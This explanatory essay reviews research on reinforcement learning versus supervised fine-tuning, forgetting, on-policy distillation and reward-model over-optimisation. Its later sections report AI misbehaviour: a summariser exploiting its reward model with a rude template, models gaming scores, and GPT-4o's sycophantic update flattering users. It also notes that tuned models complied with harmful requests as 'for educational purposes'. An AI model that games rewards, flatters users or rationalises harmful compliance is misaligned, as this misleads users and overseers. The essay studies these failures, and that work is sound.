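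Varied instructions did not help with harder puzzles, such as those with larger grids or a fifth card. For those, the demonstrations also had to include written-out reasoning. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. It still used a token-level loss on text from elsewhere, so neither the loss nor the source of the text was enough to cause the collapse. However, the demonstrations with reasoning were correct samples from a model that the researchers had first tuned with reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

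The same qualification applies to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of other tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. But reinforcement learning had drawn eight samples per problem, and when fine-tuning used as many, about 138,000 in all, it generalised about as well. Even the 98,000 or so samples with wrong final answers helped, perhaps because many of their steps were right.

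Fine-tuning on the best mixture of solutions beat reinforcement learning. In that mixture, 90 per cent of the solutions came from the version of the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from the larger Qwen3-14B. Fine-tuning can therefore transfer what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but this experiment doesn't show that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning. The average scores reflect formatting as well as reasoning. One of the fine-tuned models scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Guessing would score far higher, so the test program probably couldn't extract most of the model's answers.

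Short training can make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved in mathematics but had gained little on some other tests and got worse on others. Performance on several of these tests dipped and then recovered as training continued. After eight passes, the model's score had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent on a programming test. Repeating a small set of solutions also worked better than training once on a larger set. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave 59.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 46.8 per cent for one pass over 20,000.

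The quality of the solutions also mattered, since a lower-quality set reduced the programming score to 20.4 per cent. However, the models tuned on good solutions complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so their results show that fine-tuning can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning.

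*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* is thus good evidence about the effects of narrow demonstrations, but only weakly supports conclusions about training objectives. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still assumes that reinforcement learning generalises better for models that take images as input, but attributes this to the data and tries to close the gap by filtering the demonstrations. None of these studies varies only whether the training signal applies to each token or to the whole sample.

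### Forgetting

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at old ones. The evidence for reinforcement learning is stronger here, and one experiment comes close to separating the causes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. They trained dozens of versions with each method and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on six unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

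On the science questions they then compared four methods. SimPO is a relative of DPO that compares whole samples without a reference model.

| Method | Text | Learns from wrong samples | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Own samples | Yes | Little |
| Fine-tuning on own correct samples | Own samples | No | Little |
| Demonstration fine-tuning | From elsewhere | No | Much |
| SimPO | From elsewhere | Yes | Much |

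The difference in forgetting came from the source of the text rather than from the use of wrong samples, which another group had credited. Scoring whole samples instead of individual tokens probably doesn't explain it either, because models trained with SimPO, which scores whole samples, forgot about as much as models fine-tuned on demonstrations.

A small example shows why training on a model's own samples might protect what it already knows. Suppose a model answers "4" with probability 0.4, "four" with probability 0.1, and wrongly otherwise. Keeping only its correct samples leads to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original model, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. If the demonstrations always say "four", the model has to move 2.30 nats to reach the same accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under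 certain conditions, policy gradients with scores of 0 or 1 converge to the closest policy that is always right.

They also found that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting whatever the training method. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. (This is the divergence from the old policy to the new one; the theorem concerns the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting slightly less well.) In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate exactly which perfectly accurate policy was closest to the original model, and fine-tuning on labels drawn from that policy caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on samples from a model tuned with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. A token-level loss on given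 text can therefore preserve old skills if the text is close to what the model would have written. For the same reason, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that comparisons of forgetting depend on the target distribution as well as the objective.

Later work in other settings also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on a series of tasks, and the models forgot heavily only when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits. But the model learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning, and how far its outputs diverged did not fully predict what it forgot.

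Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute that reinforcement learning is safe in general. They argue that earlier tests used old datasets which the models had probably met in pretraining, so the skills were easy to keep. They trained models that read images on five tasks from 2025, one after another, and reinforcement learning also lost much of what it had taught earlier. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent this, because it measures divergence on prompts from the current task. What protects an old task is a small divergence on that task's own prompts. If $D$ is the average divergence per token there, the average score on the old task can change by at most

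$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} H D},$$

where $H$ is the maximum length of a sample and $B$ the range of the score. For samples of 1,000 tokens with scores between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token limits the loss to 22 percentage points. The two groups may both be right, since Shenfeld and colleagues measured broad skills from earlier training, while Luo and colleagues measured narrow skills that the model had only just learned.

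A model can also be trained on its own samples with a signal for every token. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees extra information, such as a solution or feedback. Self-distillation on mathematics raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 44.7. Training then continued with science, tool use and programming. By the end, the self-distilled model had fallen back to 34.4 per cent in mathematics and scored 9.9 per cent in tool use, while the GRPO model scored above the untuned model in every category.

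Since both methods train on the model's own samples, this is the clearest evidence that how fine-grained the signal is matters too, though the source of the signal also differed. Training on the model's own samples doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, and it helps little once the samples are out of date. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports an experiment that fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own unfiltered samples. The model's ability to follow instructions declined at every practical learning rate. As with a constant reward, the updates cancel on average at first, but single batches still change the model, and the samples then no longer match what it would produce.

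### Marking single tokens

If a finer signal trains a model faster, scoring whole samples may seem unnecessary. Suppose a labeller reads "Paris, the capital of Canada". The labeller objects to one word, and the correction is to lower the next-token probability of "Canada" after "Paris, the capital of". The usual method converts this objection into a preference between whole samples, so the reward model and reinforcement learning then have to infer which word was wrong. Labellers could instead mark bad tokens, and training could lower the probability of those tokens directly.

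This proposal resembles reinforcement learning with a horizon of one. The horizon is the number of steps over which an algorithm assigns credit for a reward, and here each token gets credit only for its own mark. A horizon this short makes sense only when rewards arrive along the way. If the only reward comes at the end, the last token gets all the credit and the rest of the policy stays unchanged. In the earlier two-token example, the model would go on choosing b 60 per cent of the time, however good b's continuations were.

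Labelling individual tokens would not remove the need for a learned judge either, because people can't label every sample that a tuning run needs. The faulty token is also not always as obvious as "Paris" in an article about Canada.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Zeqiu Wu and others had labellers mark the irrelevant or false passages in long answers, and trained separate reward models to predict each kind of fault. Tuning a language model to these scores gave better answers than tuning it to preferences between whole answers. Missing information still needed a score for the complete answer, because it isn't located at any token.

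Checking reasoning step by step follows the same idea. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and others had people judge each step of mathematics solutions. A reward model trained on these judgements was better at picking correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. Steps and sentences are easier for people to judge than tokens, because a step contains a claim they can check.

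Some reward models score segments or sentences without the extra labelling. They learn from ordinary comparisons of whole samples, by fitting the total of the segment scores to the labellers' choices. As in DPO, those choices don't directly determine how to divide the total among the segments. The segment scores can speed up reinforcement learning, but they don't recover what the labeller knew about the word "Canada".

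### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation gets token-level judgements from a model instead of people. The student (the model in training) writes a sample, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens in the same context. The advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

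If the student gives "Canada" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the advantage is −5.7. If both give a token the same probability, the advantage is zero. On average over the student's samples, these updates reduce the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab computes each token's advantage from that token's term alone, so the horizon is again one. A longer horizon would be more correct mathematically, but it did not improve results in practice.

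In one example, the student has to work out how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and it treats the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning by giving them low probabilities, but it doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

The savings can be large. The Qwen team took a small model already trained on a teacher model's texts and compared two ways of training it further. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the results.

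| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from a teacher | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the distillation with Qwen3-8B-Base. Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with answers from a reasoning model brought it to 60 per cent on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70. The company estimates that reaching 70 per cent by fine-tuning on more answers would take about two million prompts and nine times as much compute, or 30 times if the developer also had to generate the answers. It calculated both ratios by extending a trend line, and neither includes the compute used to train the teacher.

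Distillation can also repair forgetting. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83 and the document score to 41. The teacher was fixed and already had the behaviour that the company wanted to restore, whereas Wang and colleagues used self-distillation to teach new tasks. This difference partly reconciles the result with the failures of self-distillation.

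### Information in a score

A common explanation for these savings counts bits. A pass-or-fail score for a sample with success probability $p$ carries

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information on average. That is one bit if the model succeeds half the time and 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The length of the sample makes no difference. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and the version of May 2025 about 23,000. A score for the shorter of these carries less than 0.0001 bits per token.

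The model's own tokens add no information, because the model already had their probabilities. A teacher's text does, and 12,000 tokens of it carry about 17,000 bits if the student's loss averages one nat per token. In on-policy distillation, the teacher also supplies a new number for every token. According to Thinking Machines Lab, reinforcement learning provides a fixed number of bits per sample, while distillation provides a number proportional to the sample's length.

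These counts are upper limits on what a model could learn about the task, because much of a teacher's text concerns wording and neighbouring tokens often carry the same information. Thinking Machines Lab tuned Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps. With shorter samples and smaller batches as well, its training used 50 to 100 times less compute, a far smaller reduction than the ratio of bits would suggest. In another run, the copy nearly matched the teacher after training on 5,120 samples for a single prompt.

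Reinforcement learning produced the teacher in this experiment, so the saving is the difference between finding a good policy and copying one. A developer without a teacher must do both. Thinking Machines Lab draws a similar conclusion, that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute on search.

### Where token-level signals fail

Some errors can't be assigned to particular tokens. Suppose one function in a program returns a time in minutes and another expects seconds. Changing either function would fix the program, so the error isn't in one or the other. Similarly, a proof may fail because it omits the case $n = 0$, even though nothing written in it is false. A test suite or proof checker can still score the whole sample correctly, and that score may be more useful than token-level scores that penalise the wrong tokens.

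A detailed signal also repeats its errors many times within one sample. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that the student and teacher may disagree about a token only because their styles differ. Wang and colleagues saw the effect of such noise when they applied self-distillation to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. This improved results in tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed form, but worsened them in mathematics and science. They also found that a teacher that moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at every step could pick up the student's faults and pass them back, and with that setting the model collapsed during training on several tasks. Refreshing the teacher every ten steps and freezing it in between raised the average score after mathematics training from 65.3 to 71.8.

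Policies can exploit detailed scores too. If every correct step in a proof earns 0.1 points and a correct conclusion earns 1, then 30 correct but useless steps earn more than the conclusion. Thinking Machines Lab calls its teacher signal "unhackable", but only in the sense that a student with low divergence from the teacher behaves as the teacher would. The student still gets credit for copying the teacher's confident mistakes. On long tasks, the student's own output may also lead it into contexts where the teacher's probabilities are unreliable. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, describes the token-level signal as brittle in such contexts.

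The most basic limit is that the teacher must be better at the task than the student. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers models that must learn one new visual task after another, where no stronger teacher exists for the new data. Using the previous version of the model as the teacher pushes every token towards the old behaviour. The developer of the strongest available model also has no stronger teacher to use. The student must also produce text like the teacher's at least occasionally, which is why Thinking Machines Lab fine-tunes on demonstrations first.

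Self-distillation partly avoids the need for a stronger model, because a model given the solution or an error message can better judge its own attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Cursor trains its coding model Composer 2.5 with self-distillation. The method still needs a source for this extra information, and for a problem that nobody has solved, a developer may have only a program that checks the finished answer.

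## Over-optimisation as measured

A whole-sample score is usually a proxy for something harder to measure. BLEU is a proxy for translation quality, and a reward model's score is a proxy for its labellers' judgement. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy score past the point where the true score, meaning the quality that the proxy stands in for, stops rising or begins to fall. To detect this, researchers need a judge that was not used in training, and to measure it they need that judge's scores at several strengths of optimisation.

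### Early cases

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a translation network that Google trained with cross-entropy and then tuned by reinforcement learning on a sentence-level variant of BLEU. The tuning raised the network's BLEU score on English–French from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating of its translations, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44.

A year later, Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher reported a worse outcome in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They trained one news summariser with cross-entropy, one on ROUGE alone and one on a mixture of the two. The ROUGE-only model scored highest on the version of ROUGE used as its reward, but readers rated its summaries the least readable, at 4.18 out of 10, compared with 6.76 for the cross-entropy model and 7.04 for the mixture.

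Both papers compared a few finished systems, whereas Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the optimisation. They tuned several policies with PPO against an early reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, quality fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. According to OpenAI, the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries.

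The researchers' final policies were 14 and 18 nats from the reference model. They also published samples from another policy about 250 nats away. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", then insults the landlord and ends with "pls halp". Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and a secretive girlfriend used much the same words. The summaries still convey roughly what each post is about, so the policy had learned a rude template that scored well on almost any post.

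Another test suggests that the plea for help came from the reward model's preference for such questions. The researchers took summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to each one. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, the same size as the one behind the rude template, scored the version with the added question higher about two-thirds of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only a quarter of the time.

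### Length bias

Even the policies that Stiennon and colleagues kept showed a milder distortion, writing summaries close to the maximum permitted length. Correcting for length lowered the larger model's win rate from 70 to 65 per cent. The correction used a logistic regression to predict the labellers' choices from the identity of the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero predicts the choice between summaries of equal length.

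The bias towards longer summaries came partly from the labellers and partly from the reward model. Given two summaries from the larger supervised model, labellers chose the longer one 57 per cent of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 60 per cent of the time. With summaries from the smaller supervised model, both figures were 54 per cent. On these ordinary pairs, the reward model therefore exaggerated the labellers' preference for length only slightly, if at all. The difference is clearer in summaries that labellers had edited to improve them. When the edit made a summary longer, people chose the edited version 89 per cent of the time, and the reward model scored it higher equally often. When the edit made a summary shorter, the reward model favoured the edited version less often than people did.

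Labellers can strongly prefer longer summaries. On a seven-point scale, they gave the first three sentences of a news article 6.23 on average and the published highlights 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50 per cent longer. Correcting for length lowered the 6.23 to 5.68, which removed four fifths of the gap. The preference may be reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. A policy that writes summaries as long as the limit allows may be producing what its labellers want, and it over-optimises only if the eventual readers want something shorter.

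### A gold model in place of people

Collecting enough human judgements to measure a full curve is too expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated the score from a gold model as the true score. The gold model was the six-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human choices.

The researchers used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of samples and labelled the higher-scoring sample in each pair as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each small model then supplied the proxy score for PPO or best-of-n. The starting policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on demonstrations. The researchers shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation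 of one.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives the answers that best-of-$n$ returned as $n$ grew, using a proxy with only 12 million parameters.

| $n$ | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
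| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only rise with $n$, but the gold score moves up and down. It rises and then falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions. The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in, since in this example it scores the pothole higher than the sponge, which is the usual answer.

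### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that one simple curve fits the average gold score for each method. Both curves use the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how soon it starts to fall.

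The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the product rule gives a slope of $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak, $d$ | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
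| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
| Gold score back to its starting level, $d$ | $\alpha/\beta$ | $\exp(\alpha/\beta)$ |
| KL divergence there, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

(One chart in the paper labels $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum score, but it is the position of the maximum.)

The numbers in this example are invented. If $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.12$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 0.75 standard deviations. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning, the peak is at 20 nats, with a gain of 0.90 standard deviations. Lowering $\beta$ by 10% moves the best-of-n peak from 6.25 to 7.7 nats, but it moves the reinforcement learning peak from 20 to 35. The reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so small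 errors in the fit move it a lot, and a value of $\beta$ from one run is a poor guide to when to stop another.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The curve predicted the new gold scores well. The researchers say the reinforcement learning curve probably doesn't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. They tried forms with a finite slope, but these either extrapolated worse or needed another constant. They found no satisfactory curve for the proxy scores.

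### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies made over-optimisation milder. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ changed, falling as the proxy grew. By the formulas above, a smaller $\beta$ moves the peak further out and, if the peak is beyond 1 nat, makes it higher.

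More comparisons also raised the gold score, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Larger proxies did not need fewer comparisons to become useful, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The researchers say that some of their other internal findings contradict this result, so it may be peculiar to the set-up.

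They also suspected that any two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data. The evidence for this was weak. If they were right, a developer could use that loss to estimate a reward model's robustness before tuning a language model to it.

In this experiment, a larger policy was no better at exploiting the proxy. A policy with six billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the tuning. But the gold scores of the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to rule out a trend at larger scales. The researchers also warn that their curves may not hold for models that, unlike these, are capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

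### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that runs with and without one reached the same gold score at a given divergence from the policy's starting point. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which a developer could also achieve by ending the run sooner.

At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. The researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments because it widened the gap between the two scores. They had some evidence that the result is sensitive to the training settings, so it does not prove that penalties are useless in general. PPO also limits how far each batch can move the policy, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

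These experiments measure the error between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its data, but not the error between the gold model and people. A gold model trained on the judgements of the labellers who preferred copied summaries would have learned that preference and given copying higher scores. The proxies and the gold model also belong to the same family of networks, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. But the human labellers' judgements in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment also rose and then fell, so this pattern is not just a result of using a model as the judge.

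### The same hump without a reward model

DPO and its relatives have no separate reward model to exploit, but their policies can also get worse with too much training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which differ in how they penalise the policy for ranking a pair wrongly or by too small a margin, and tried each with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model. GPT-4 compared the tuned models' summaries with the human-written ones, and the models' win rate served as the true score.

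With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under a loose constraint, policies often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. They then got worse as the divergence kept growing, even though no comparison had yet been repeated. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest declined less, and with IPO it hardly declined at all.

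Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore show that the win rate rises and then falls, but not which of the two curves it follows.

Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly predicted the win rate well among models of the same size. A fall in the probability of the chosen samples, which often worries people who use DPO, was not a reliable sign of trouble either, because the win rate at first improved as this probability fell and got worse only after it had fallen a long way. A developer who tunes with DPO therefore has to judge fresh samples during training to find out when to stop.

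Length bias appears here too. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward of a model's samples they could predict from length alone. Length predicted more of it in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more under a tight constraint than under a loose one. They suspect that a model that has little capacity or is tightly constrained learns simple features first. Adding a correction for length to the training objective did not remove the hump and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features the policies exploited.

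### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. The largest achievable gain in the true score grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the furthest that the policy may move from the reference model. Beyond $K \approx \log M$, moving further brings no more gain unless the developer also collects more comparisons.

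The proof simplifies the problem by assuming that every possible sample has a true score drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the samples are suitable answers. The reference model selects among these independently of their scores, so its average score is $\mu$. The tuned policy's selection can depend on the comparisons.

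The limit from $K$ follows from the formula for the penalised optimum, which implies that no policy's penalised score can exceed $\beta \log Z$. Applying this to the true score $R$ of the chosen sample, with a penalty coefficient of $1/t$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R - \mu] \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{1}{t} \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] = \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

In the last step, the logarithm equals $t^2\sigma^2/2$ because the distribution is normal. The inequality holds for every positive $t$, and its right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

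The limit from $M$ comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different samples, and they reveal nothing about the others, so picking an uncompared sample gains nothing on average. For a given prompt, about $2pM$ of the compared samples are suitable. Let $G$ be the amount by which the best of these exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Then $e^{tG}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i - \mu)}$ over the suitable samples, and the average of this sum is $2pM e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Since $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[G]}$ cannot exceed the average of $e^{tG}$ (Jensen's inequality), taking logarithms gives

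$$\mathbb{E}[G] \le \frac{\log(1 + 2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This has the same form as the first bound, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. Its minimum is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, and the policy's gain cannot exceed the smaller of the two limits.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to this bound. With $M$ comparisons, a developer can compare every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ samples, which ranks the whole set. A policy that picks the highest-ranked suitable sample, as far as the KL budget allows, achieves a gain within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound when $K$ and $p\sqrt{M}$ are large. The result still holds with noisy labels, though it may take more comparisons.

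Under this law, the limit set by the data rises very slowly as comparisons are added. If every sample suits every prompt, so that $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only 37 per cent, from 3.77 to 5.16 standard deviations.

The theory predicts a plateau but no decline. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the true score given the comparisons, so the average true score of the chosen samples always equals their average proxy score. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore involve proxies that are worse estimates than this one.

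### The test of the new law

A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold model. It labelled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat site, all written by a small Qwen3 model. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They drew 8,192 samples for each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any $n$.

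They fitted the peaks with a curve of the form $a + b f(M)$ and compared four choices of $f$. The table gives the share of the variation that each curve explains ($R^2$) in some of the best-of-n tests.

| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
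| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The noisy labels differed from the exact ones in about a third of the comparisons. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the penalised optimum, which they approximated by giving each of the 8,192 samples a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score.

The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker. A statistical test favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but could not separate the two curves for the 1.7-billion proxy with noisy labels and exponential weights. It could not separate them for the smallest proxy in any setting, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. The curves are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only runs from 6.4 to 12.6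 in these experiments, a range where $\sqrt{\log M}$ is almost linear in $\log M$, and because each fit has only ten points.

The tests provide little evidence about the other half of the formula, the switch from one limit to the other. Best-of-8,192 moves only 8 nats from the reference model. If every sample suited every prompt, the KL limit would replace the data limit at about 1,500 comparisons, yet the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000. This is consistent with the theory, which sets an upper bound and allows a small $p$. But nobody measured $p$, so the results match the predicted shape of the curve without testing its predicted height.

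Like the earlier study, this one used no human labels. It also trained no policies, since both methods only select or reweight samples from a fixed model. The researchers found each peak by consulting the gold model, which a developer tuning to real preferences cannot do. They added data by adding prompts, so they did not test the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts. The true scores were not exactly normal, and in the four prompts the researchers examined, all the distributions leaned towards low scores. The square-root curve fitted anyway, which is mildly encouraging for its use outside the simplified model.

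### Cases in current systems

A model games a score when it gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Gaming counts as over-optimisation in training only if training towards that score, or a similar one, caused it. Reports about current systems often describe gaming without establishing that such training caused it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should not have. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had looked good in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with users.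 If the diagnosis is right, this is over-optimisation in training, in a widely used product. The evidence is much weaker than a measured curve, however, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and its account does not compare quality at different strengths of the new reward.

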